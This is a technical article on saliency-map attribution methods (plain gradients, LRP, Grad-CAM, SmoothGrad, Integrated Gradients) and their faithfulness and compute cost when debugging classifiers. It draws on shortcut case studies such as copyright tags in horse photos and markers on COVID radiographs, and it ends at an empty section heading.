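# Speed and faithfulness in saliency maps: when a cheap gradient explanation is enough for debugging and when it is not

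## Saliency maps, faithfulness and sufficient evidence

A saliency map gives each part of an input a score for how much that part mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. If a model labels a photograph "dog", the map has a value for every pixel or region, and software usually displays the values as a heat map over the image. The bright area may cover the dog's face. It may also cover the sofa behind the dog, and then a developer has something to look into. In text the scores go to words, or to tokens, the word fragments that language models take as input. Any procedure that produces such scores is an attribution method. (Vision scientists also use "saliency map" for maps of where people look first in a scene, which is a different subject.)

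Deep neural networks created the demand for saliency maps because, according to *Salience Maps* (Bau, 2024), they compute their outputs through long chains of layers that are hard to follow, and their raw inputs, such as single pixels, mean little on their own. In an older kind of model, where a short formula connects age or heart rate to the output, a person can read the reasons off the formula. A deep network has to be analyzed after training. A post-hoc explanation is any account of a model's output that is produced after training without changing the model.

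### From a forward pass to a map

A neural network classifier is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set by training. In a forward pass, each layer takes weighted sums of the values before it, starting with the pixels, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. A system making a yes-or-no decision instead compares its score with a threshold. The distance between the two, called the decision margin, is often used as a measure of confidence.

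A backward pass goes through the same layers in reverse and computes derivatives using the chain rule. During training, these derivatives show how the error would change with each weight. A saliency map instead uses the derivatives of one class's score with respect to the input, with the weights held fixed. These derivatives form the input gradient, which gives the rate at which the score would rise or fall if each input value changed slightly.

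Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient of a class score to make saliency maps for a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. If the score were a linear function of the image, S(I) = w·I + b, the magnitude of each weight in w would show how much its pixel counts. A deep network is far from linear, but close to a given image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a function of this form, with w equal to the derivative of S at that image. One backward pass computes all of w. A colour pixel has three values in w, so Simonyan and colleagues used the largest of the three magnitudes as the pixel's saliency. For a companion technique that generates an image to maximise a class score, they preferred the logit to the probability because a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall, and the same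 problem affects the gradient of a probability.

For text, the gradient is taken with respect to each word's embedding, the list of numbers a classifier converts the word into, because a word itself can't be changed by a small amount. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, tried this on three networks that classify the sentiment of sentences, with 60 numbers per word. For "I hate the movie", all three networks had high saliency on "hate" and much less on the other words. To rank whole words, *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) uses the overall magnitude of each word's derivatives. Another common method multiplies the gradient by the embedding and sums the products. As Feng, Wallace and colleagues explain in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), this estimates how much the model's confidence would drop if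 the word were removed, without a separate run for every word.

All of this requires access to the model's internals. Methods that use gradients or internal activations are called white-box methods, while black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. The forward-equivalent, which is the computation in one forward pass, is a convenient unit for comparing how much computation these methods need. One forward pass plus one backward pass takes about three forward-equivalents.

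*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) points out that the gradient explains a variation in the score rather than the score itself. For a car detector, it shows what would make the image more or less a car, but the person looking at the map probably wanted to know what makes it a car. In an example from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), yellow flowers partly hide a rooster in a photograph. The gradient map marks flower pixels because changing them in the right way would uncover more of the rooster and raise the score. The map correctly shows the score's sensitivity to those pixels, but it would be a mistake to read the flowers as evidence of a rooster.

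### Convincing maps and faithful maps

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, from faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model relied on. People tend to confuse the two. In their worst case, a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and a judge mistakes a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning.

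Saliency maps can help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that marks random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would do better than users without it, because the odd-looking maps would warn them off the wrong answers, but none of the maps would reflect how the model reached its answer. A person's approval is no better as a test of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by eye whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the map.

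Measurements also show that a method can agree better with people while finding words that matter less to the model. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compared several ways of scoring the words in film reviews, using a classifier that labeled nearly all the reviews correctly as positive or negative. Annotators had marked the passages that justify each label. Attention weights, which the classifier uses internally to combine its tokens, agreed best with the annotators, scoring 0.417 on a precision-recall measure where random scores reached 0.259. LIME, a black-box method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input, scored 0.280. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest cut the classifier's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words.

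A developer who rejects every saliency map that looks wrong will also reject the maps that show shortcuts, which are often what a developer is looking for when debugging. A model takes a shortcut when it relies on a spurious signal, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* gives an example in which a network labels an image of a dog sitting by a book as "greyhound". Grad-CAM, a method that applies gradients to the features in a late layer of the network, highlights only the area of the book, and the chapter dismisses this as making no sense. The map may make no sense, but the network might also have used the book, and the chapter itself stresses that there is no ground truth to compare with.

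Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable. An explanation is an approximation and loses information, so for any method someone will find inputs where it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to judge faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no, and to learn for which models, tasks and regions of the input space a method is faithful enough to be useful. They also treat a heat map as a claim that can be tested by erasing the parts of the input it marks as important, which should change the model's decision.

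### Sufficiency and necessity

To turn that stress test into numbers, one has to fix what "erased" means. An image classifier cannot take an image with a hole in it, so something must stand in for the missing part: black, grey, a blur, an average colour, or in text a special mask token. This stand-in is the baseline. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, divide an image x into regions and write x_S for the image that keeps the regions in a set S and takes everything else from the baseline. With f as the model's response on a scale from 0 to 1, for instance the probability of the class in question, they define

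- sufficiency of S = f(x_S)
- necessity of S = 1 − f(x without S)

Suppose a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 on a full photograph, 0.90 when only the head is visible, and 0.85 when only the head is greyed out. The head then has a sufficiency of 0.90 and a necessity of 0.15. It is enough for the label, but the model hardly needs it because the body is nearly enough too.

Definitions vary between papers, which can confuse readers. DeYoung and colleagues measure drops from the original output, so their sufficiency is f(x) − f(x_S), and a *low* value is good. They call necessity comprehensiveness and define it as f(x) − f(x without S), where a high value is good. Subtracting from f(x) is useful because, if the model gave the full image only 0.5, the formula 1 − f(x without S) would assign a necessity of 0.5 even to an empty set.

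*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) replaces the single baseline with draws from a reference distribution and averages the model's outputs. A set of features S is sufficient if the average output with S held fixed is within a tolerance of f(x). It is necessary if replacing S with random draws, while keeping the other features fixed, brings the average output within that tolerance of the average when every feature is drawn at random. This is stricter than requiring only that the output change. A sufficient set can fail to be necessary because the remaining features also carry important information. But the paper proves that a sufficient set and a necessary set must share at least one feature if the tolerance is small enough and one of the two sets keeps its property no matter which features are added to it.

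Two toy models illustrate the difference and how the gradient relates to it. Each has two inputs, a and b, both equal to 1, with a baseline of 0.

- If f = a × b, removing either input brings the output to 0. Each is necessary and neither is sufficient alone. The gradient is 1 for both.
- If f is a + b capped at 1, either input alone keeps the output at 1. Each is sufficient and neither is necessary. The gradient is 0 for both, since at a + b = 2 a small change does nothing.

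In the capped model, a gradient map would be blank even though each input is sufficient evidence on its own. The map correctly shows that a tiny change would have no effect, but sufficiency concerns a large change, from the actual value to the baseline. Trained networks show such conflicts too. In one of the sentiment classifiers of Li and colleagues, the clause with the higher saliency would by itself have received the opposite label.

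Sufficient evidence is also not always plausible. Feng and colleagues gave a reading-comprehension model the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and repeatedly removed the least important word from the question, as long as the answer stayed the same. When only the word "did" was left, the model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence had risen from 0.78 to 0.91.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, think that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which measure is the right one. They compare sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third criterion, infidelity, which uses the scores to predict how the output will respond to specified changes in the input and penalises the squared error. For each pair of criteria, they construct a case in which the two rank a pair of explanations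 in opposite orders. They conclude that the choice of criterion has to be justified by the use at hand. That seems right for debugging. A test of sufficiency suits someone worried that a watermark alone can trigger a label, but finding out whether the model would still work without the watermark requires a test of necessity.

### A ladder of evidence

We can order the available methods roughly by how much computation they require. Each tests something different about the model.

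| Rung | Procedure | Question |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | Differentiate the class score with respect to the input | What would a tiny change to each part do? |
| Averaged gradients | Average gradients over noisy copies of the input, or along a path from a baseline to the input | What would tiny changes do on average, nearby or along that path? |
| Masking tests | Replace the marked parts, or all the others, with a baseline and run the model again | Are these parts needed, or enough, with this baseline? |
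| Subset search | Run masking tests on many candidate sets and keep the best | Which small set of parts scores best among those tried? |
| Formal proof | Check all permitted values of the other parts mathematically | Can any permitted change to the other parts alter the class? |

The second rung has two main versions. Raw gradient maps look noisy, so *SmoothGrad* (2017) averages the maps of several copies of the image with random noise added. The averaged maps are cleaner, which makes them more plausible, but whether they are more faithful has to be tested separately. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline, often a black image, to the real image. Bau notes that the pixel scores then sum exactly to the difference between the model's outputs for the two images. This property is useful for bookkeeping but is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a method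 that has it passes a test of it trivially, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) remarks.

Masking can check an existing map or produce a new one. To produce one, an experimenter can slide a grey square across an image and record how much the score drops at each position. Bau objects to such maps because the shape and filling of the mask are arbitrary. *PhaseWin* (2026) treats search as a separate family because search builds a set of regions directly, whereas other methods score the regions first. Searching for a set is useful because two regions may matter little separately but a lot together, so the best set of five may not be the five regions with the highest individual scores. A search returns the best set it tried, but a better one may exist.

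Only the top rung comes with a guarantee. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) defines a set of features as sufficient if the predicted class stays the same whatever values the other features take within a chosen distance of the original input. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any single feature would make it insufficient. There may be several minimal sets. In the capped toy model above, a alone and b alone both qualify if the other input can take any value between 0 and 1.

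A method that takes more compute is not automatically more faithful, because a proof of sufficiency covers only changes within a chosen distance. If that distance is so small that no permitted change to the whole image affects the class, then the empty set is provably sufficient, and a developer learns nothing from the proof about which parts mattered. A black baseline would usually lie far outside that distance, so a masking test that takes less compute could be more informative.

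### What debugging means

Debugging a model, before or after release, means finding out why it makes errors or will make them. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) also use the word for fixing errors, but a saliency map can only help with diagnosis. They define a bug as any contamination of training or prediction that makes a model give wrong outputs or learn associations that will lead to errors. The second part of this definition matters because a model that relies on a shortcut may do very well on test data where the shortcut holds.

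Adebayo and colleagues sort bugs by where they arise. Some come from the training data, such as wrong labels or spurious signals. Others are in the model, for instance when faulty code resets some of the trained weights. A third group arises at the time of use, when inputs differ from the training data or are preprocessed differently. Faithfulness matters in all of these cases because, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of an error and lead the developer to correct the wrong thing.

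Adebayo and colleagues planted a bug in a classifier so that they would know its cause. They trained the classifier on images in which every bird appeared against sky and every dog against bamboo forest, then tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo forest without animals. It told the two apart with 97 percent accuracy, so the background was sufficient evidence for this model, and any faithful map of its decisions would have to show the background.

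## What developers use saliency maps for

In practice, developers rarely know in advance whether a model has a bug or what the bug is. Most of the evidence on how they use saliency maps comes from interviews and small surveys, which show what kinds of use exist more reliably than how common each kind is.

### Who looks at the maps and how they choose them

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organizations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanations, and the rest described how their organizations used them. The most common kind of explanation was a set of scores for input features. Engineers used these scores to check a model before release far more often than organizations showed them to the people affected by the model's decisions. Most of the organizations that used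 explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, so the sample probably overrepresents organizations interested in the subject.

One company in the study wanted to detect facial expressions in videos of drivers. Its engineers used gradient-based heat maps to find out why the smile detector fired on faces that weren't smiling. This worked on tiny datasets, but they could not do it for 100 million frames. Averaging the maps didn't help because the same pixel may show a mouth in one video and a window in another.

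*Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports similar complaints from five engineers who build image models. All five had strong reasons for using maps, mainly to judge whether a model would handle unfamiliar images. But one normally looks only at the maps for a category with many errors, and another, whose classifier has over 4,000 classes, looks at only a few major ones. A third said that judging a model by its maps is often "cherry picking", because nobody can tell whether a few examples represent a pattern or noise.

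Developers seem to choose saliency methods with little regard for faithfulness. In *Saliency Cards*, Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine people, and the eight who already used saliency methods had all picked theirs because it was popular in earlier work. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

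In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations for a network that predicts a defendant's risk of reoffending. About a third of the reasons for preferring one explanation concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched intuition. Of the 14 people who had met disagreements in their own work, 12 (86 percent) used a personal rule of thumb or did not know how to resolve them. The other two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

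Companies also choose explanation methods by intuition, which favours plausible explanations. In the study by Bhatt and colleagues, a firm that explains credit models criticised LIME because its explanations were unexpected and counterintuitive. This may have been due to LIME's random sampling or to the models relying on spurious correlations.

When two methods disagree, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that both explain the same output, divide the input into the same parts and use the same baseline, and then checking that neither is a poor approximation of what it is meant to compute. A disagreement is real only if it remains after these checks, and many would disappear. A plain gradient and a score from SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect when it joins different combinations of the other features, measure different things, so there is no reason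 to expect them to agree.

Newer surveys had mixed results. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), only 4 of 15 experts said that their explanation methods satisfied their goals. In *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 37 professionals who use language models for programming responded more favorably. They saw scores for whole parts of a prompt, such as one requirement for the code, and found that the scores helped them judge the model's output. Their answers are evidence of plausibility, but a separate experiment, in which text that had no influence on the output received very low scores, is better evidence of faithfulness.

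### Five uses and the claim behind each

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of Grad-CAM and related methods, distinguishes fast debugging tools from faithful explanations. Which one a user needs depends largely on what they plan to claim about the model.

The least demanding use is a first look at errors. An engineer opens the maps of some misclassified images and assumes only that the bright regions may be related to the mistakes. If that is wrong, the engineer has lost a few minutes.

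A developer who uses a saliency map to check a suspected shortcut is claiming that the model relies on a particular feature and that its output would change if the feature did. One company had detectors for smiles and for raised cheeks, and the saliency maps for the cheek detector highlighted the mouth. People raise their cheeks when they smile, so it was reasonable to suspect that the detector relied on the mouth. Testing this would require faces in which only the mouth or only the cheeks move.

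Developers use saliency maps to compare model versions and judge which one relies on better evidence and should therefore do better on new data. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, tested this with two classifiers that sort newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One learned from the raw posts, which contain giveaways such as authors' names, and the other from posts with many of these giveaways removed. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0 percent against 88.6) but less accurate on a new collection of websites (57.3 percent against 69.0). Crowd workers with no training in machine learning compared explanations of the two classifiers and were good at picking the one that did better on the websites, despite its lower accuracy on held-out posts.

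Explaining a decision to a customer or regulator requires the strongest claim, that a particular feature decided the case, perhaps even by a stated amount. The firm that explains credit models gave Bhatt and colleagues the example "55% of the decision was decided by your age". The customer cannot check such a number, while an engineer with access to the model could at least change the age and run the model again.

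Repairing a model by removing a feature assumes both that the model uses the feature and that it would perform better without it. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, crowd workers marked words in the explanations that they thought the newsgroup classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. After three rounds, which took each chain of workers just under 11 minutes, the retrained classifiers did better on the websites.

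Sun and colleagues had 12 engineers repair a gender classifier more directly, by correcting its saliency maps. Their tool picked out images whose maps covered objects other than the person, and the engineers outlined the area each map should have covered. Retraining then penalised both wrong predictions and wrong maps. Every participant got a more accurate model with better maps than existing techniques produced. The improvement in accuracy is more convincing than the improvement in the maps, because training that rewards good maps may improve them without stopping the model from relying on the background.

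### Wolves, horses and chest radiographs

*Why Should I Trust You?* deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course then saw ten of its predictions, including two errors, one on a husky in snow and one on a wolf without snow. Before seeing any explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow or the background as a possible cue. After seeing LIME's explanations for the same images, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the cue.

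In this experiment, confirmation of the shortcut came from the 60 photographs, before the explanations. The experiment therefore shows that people can recognize a shortcut in a good map, but not that maps reveal unknown shortcuts. It also had no comparison group that looked at the ten photographs twice without explanations, so the second look may account for part of the change.

The horse classifier comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The paper compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes local image patterns and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. They performed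 almost equally well on horses, with average precision of 81.6 and 80.5 percent.

Lapuschkin and colleagues made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the model and at each layer divides it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. The deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider. For some images, the older model's map mostly highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a small copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in the years researchers had been using the benchmark.

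The researchers then edited the photographs. When they removed the tag, the older model no longer recognized a horse it had got right before, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits showed that the tag affected the older model's answers, whereas a map might highlight a tag merely because it is conspicuous. *Feature salience* (2026), which includes experiments with watermarks, concludes that explanations follow how salient a feature is rather than how informative it is for the task.

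Lapuschkin and colleagues also found a way to deal with thousands of maps. They shrank each map to a 20-by-20 grid, linked it to its most similar neighbours and applied spectral clustering, which looks for well-separated groups in the resulting network. For the older model's horse maps, this gave four groups:

- the horse and rider
- hurdles and other riding scenery
- the tag in upright photographs
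- the tag in wide photographs

Clustering the photographs instead of their saliency maps did not reveal the tag. Clustering the maps also revealed a shortcut in the deep network, which relied partly on the padding added to make aeroplane photographs square, usually a strip of plain blue. People had already looked through maps for all 20 classes and missed this. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The company with 100 million video frames could use clustering, although a person would still have to work out what each group of maps had in common.

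DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, had reason to suspect that their networks relied on shortcuts before they used saliency maps. They trained the networks following the approach of several published COVID-19 detectors. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital, so the networks could use any difference between the sources to predict the label. On radiographs from hospitals in Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. Performance also dropped for simpler models, and for the original networks when the researchers counted as positive only the Spanish images in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

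DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients to make saliency maps, which suggested which parts of the image the networks were using. Expected Gradients is a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case radiographs of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, the shoulders and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side.

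To test whether the letters affected the prediction, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative radiograph. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, about a million-fold increase in the odds. When they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control, none lowered the positive image's log odds as much, and only four raised the negative image's as much. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, also raised the log odds far more than moving most random patches did.

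This check takes roughly a thousand forward passes per image. The researchers also trained networks to turn negative radiographs into convincing positive ones, and vice versa, to see what would change. The networks altered the lungs, but often also the letters and image borders. Training each network took about a week on a graphics card, compared with five hours for a detector.

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports similar maps for another detector, with bright spots on wiring, tubes and annotations, and says they "possibly" show reliance on shortcuts. The caution is appropriate because the finding rests on maps alone.

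### Do maps add anything to looking at the data?

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, doubts that attributing decisions to input features has much practical use. A map describes the model's response to one input, so it is a poor guide to very different inputs. He argues that a developer could learn the same things by running the model on test examples and noting which features go with which answers. He knew of no study that had compared maps with this simpler practice. He allowed one exception, a project in which scores for single tokens helped people write texts that fooled a classifier, though the project took a lot of human effort.

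The COVID-19 case partly supports him, because the first sign of trouble was a drop in performance on new data, which can be detected without a saliency map. But the drop did not show what the networks were relying on. Testing at other hospitals can also miss a shortcut that works there, and DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patients' positioning carried over between their datasets.

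The wolf experiment comes close to the comparison Casper wanted. Of the 27 students, 12 saw the problem from examples alone, and 13 more saw it once they had explanations, though the second look itself may have helped. The horse photographs are a stronger counterexample because they had been open to inspection for years. A sports car with a horse photographer's copyright tag is certainly a very different input, and the map gave the researchers the idea of making it, though the map alone didn't establish how the model would treat such a picture.

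*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes a modest view of this kind and treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. On this view, a map that is quick to compute can be wrong fairly often and still be worth making, as long as its suggestions are also quick to check. This is a good defence of maps that make a developer suspect a problem, but it does not cover maps that look fine and lead a developer to stop searching, as could have happened with the aeroplanes. Published success stories also leave out the suspicions that led to no useful finding, so we can't use them to estimate how often a map is worth following up. One engineer told Sun and colleagues that the maps for a model's mistakes were "totally unreasonable" but gave no clue to the cause, and many of the failures remained unsolved.

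## Making a cheap map and counting its cost

A saliency map that only has to suggest where to look should take little compute to make. The fastest kinds need one gradient pass, which consists of a forward pass and a backward pass and takes about as much compute as three forward passes. The usual improvements repeat that gradient pass dozens or hundreds of times.

### Maps from one gradient pass

Let S(x) be the logit of the class in question and x_i a single input value, such as the red value of one pixel. The plain gradient gives that value the score

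- M_i = ∂S(x) / ∂x_i

Simonyan and colleagues used this kind of map, but they averaged ten for each photograph, computed from cropped and mirrored versions of it, so each published map took ten gradient passes.

Input times gradient multiplies each derivative by the input value itself:

- x_i × ∂S(x) / ∂x_i

In a linear model with weights w, multiplying the gradient by the input gives w_i × x_i, exactly the amount that input i adds to the score. The multiplication takes almost no compute and the maps look sharper, but *SmoothGrad* warns that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. An edge in the image can appear in the product even where the gradient has no edge. If the software stores black as 0, black pixels always score 0, so the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognizes the ball.

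The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which exposed the copyright tags in the horse photographs, is

- R_j = Σ_k R_k × (a_j w_jk) / (Σ_i a_i w_ik)

Here a_j is the output of unit j, w_jk is the weight connecting it to unit k in the next layer, and R_k is the share of the score that unit k has already received. The procedure needs one forward pass and one backward pass, so it takes about as much computation as a gradient. In a network without constant terms whose only nonlinear function is the ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, the basic rule gives the same map as input times gradient. Versions used in practice modify the rule, for instance by treating positive and negative contributions differently.

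Because LRP works layer by layer, its map can depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give two small networks that have the same output for every input:

- f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))
- g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, f and g both output 1. In f, the last unit receives 3 and −1 from the layer below, so the rule splits the output into 1.5 and −0.5. In g, it receives 2 and −1, so the rule splits the output into 2 and −1. The gradient is the same for both because it depends only on the function. LRP also needs a rule for every type of layer, so adapting it to a network with an unusual layer takes engineering time.

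Grad-CAM makes its map inside the network. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that each respond to some pattern in the image. Write A_k(u, v) for the value of feature map k at position (u, v). The method then has four steps:

1. Compute the derivative of the class logit with respect to every A_k(u, v).
2. Average these derivatives over all positions, which gives one weight α_k for each feature map.
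3. Add up the weighted feature maps and set negative totals to zero: L(u, v) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A_k(u, v)).
4. Stretch the grid to the size of the image.

Grad-CAM's backward pass can stop at the chosen layer, so in principle it takes slightly less computation than a plain gradient. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) describes Grad-CAM as a variation on input times gradient, applied to a late layer after averaging the gradient over positions. *Grad-CAM* (2016) gives the grid size as 14 by 14 for two well-known networks of the time, so each cell is 16 pixels wide on an image 224 pixels wide. A map this coarse can show that the model responds to a corner of the image but will not separate a small watermark from what is next to it.

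### Maps from many gradient passes

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of n noisy copies of the image:

- (1/n) × Σ_j M(x + ε_j), where each ε_j is random Gaussian noise

The maps are averaged because derivatives can change sharply over tiny distances. *SmoothGrad* shows this by moving an image along a line so short that the first and last versions look identical to a person. The network classified every version correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. The paper recommends noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel, and about 50 copies, beyond which the maps hardly changed. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) settled on similar values, 5 to 20 percent and about 50 copies. In both papers, the choice of values rests mostly on how the maps look. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*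 (2023) notes a small loss from averaging, since the average describes the neighbourhood of the image less precisely than the plain gradient describes the image itself.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, follows a straight path from a baseline x′ to the input x:

- IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × the average of ∂F/∂x_i over the points x′ + α(x − x′), for α from 0 to 1

F is the output being explained. Software approximates the average gradient over the path by averaging the gradients at m evenly spaced steps, each of which takes one gradient pass. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) points out that the plain gradient is the gradient at the end of this path, α = 1. If F has flattened out by then, the plain gradient is zero, but the earlier steps still contribute.

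Integrated Gradients improves on the blank gradient map for one of the two toy models from the start, but it gives both models the same map. For a + b capped at 1, with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so each input scores 0.5. For a × b, each derivative rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the path, so each input again scores 0.5. The maps don't show that either input is enough on its own in the first model, while the second needs both.

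The scores should add up to F(x) − F(x′), so developers can quickly check whether they have used enough steps. For a × b, 20 steps give each input 0.525 instead of 0.5, for a total of 1.05 when the difference is 1. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 percent of the difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) compared maps of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with 300-step maps of the same model and found that 128 steps were enough.

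| Method | Gradient passes | Forward-equivalents, at three per pass | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 3 | Output, sign |
| Input times gradient | 1 | 3 | Output, which value counts as zero |
| LRP | 1, with a modified backward pass | About 3 | Rule for each layer |
| Grad-CAM | 1, stopping at the chosen layer | Up to 3 | Output, layer |
| SmoothGrad | About 50 | About 150 | Noise level, number of copies |
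| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 | 60 to 900 | Output, baseline, number of steps |

### Choices that change the map

Two people who report using the same method may have explained different outputs. *Grad-CAM* differentiates the logit, Sundararajan and colleagues used the probability for an image classifier, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives the log-probability as its example. The differences follow from the softmax formula. If p_k is the probability of class k, the gradient of the log-probability of class c is

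- ∇ log p_c = ∇S_c − Σ_k p_k ∇S_k

The second term subtracts whatever raises the logits of the likely classes in general. If wheels raise the "car" and "truck" logits equally and no other class is likely, they disappear from the log-probability map but remain in the logit map. The gradient of the probability is p_c times the expression above, so for a single image it gives the same map as the log-probability after rescaling. This equivalence doesn't hold for Integrated Gradients, because p_c changes along the path.

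A developer who wants to know why a model chose "truck" over "car" can investigate more directly by taking the gradient of the "truck" logit minus the "car" logit. *SmoothGrad* does something similar for photographs of two objects, subtracting the rescaled map for one class from the map for the other. Separate maps for several classes each need their own backward pass but can share a forward pass.

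Whether to keep the signs of the scores depends on the data. In a dataset of white digits on black, a positive gradient is consistently evidence for the class. For ordinary photographs, *SmoothGrad* found absolute values clearer, possibly because the gradient is negative for a dark ball on a bright background and positive for a bright ball on a dark one. However, taking absolute values removes the distinction between evidence for and against a class, which a developer may need. When the map is displayed, a few pixels often have such extreme values that the rest looks black, so *SmoothGrad* caps the values at the 99th percentile.

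For the baseline, Sundararajan and colleagues want an input that scores near zero and contains no signal. A near-zero score alone is not enough, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score is exactly zero, and a map computed from that baseline would partly describe the alteration. A black image usually meets both conditions, but then x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so the map again gives the black ball no attribution. For text, they use an embedding of all zeros. No word has this embedding, but training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings, so zero reasonably represents "no information".

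Grad-CAM users must choose a layer. A second paper titled *Grad-CAM* (2016) recommends the last convolutional layers, which should best balance recognizing whole objects with recording where things are. "The last layer" can be ambiguous. The network in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* ended in a convolution, a ReLU and a normalization step, and the researchers tried Grad-CAM on each.

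Repeated passes also need more memory if they run together. The *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* in the documentation for Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods, lists the memory for a plain gradient as proportional to the number of examples times the number of features. Integrated Gradients multiplies this by the number of steps, because the library expands each input into all the points on its path. With 300 steps, a single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels becomes about 45 million numbers, and the software must also store every layer's intermediate values for the backward pass. To save memory, it can process the batch one chunk at a time and add up the results. Larger batches use a graphics card more efficiently, which saves time, but the amount of computation stays the same.

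### Measured costs and faithfulness

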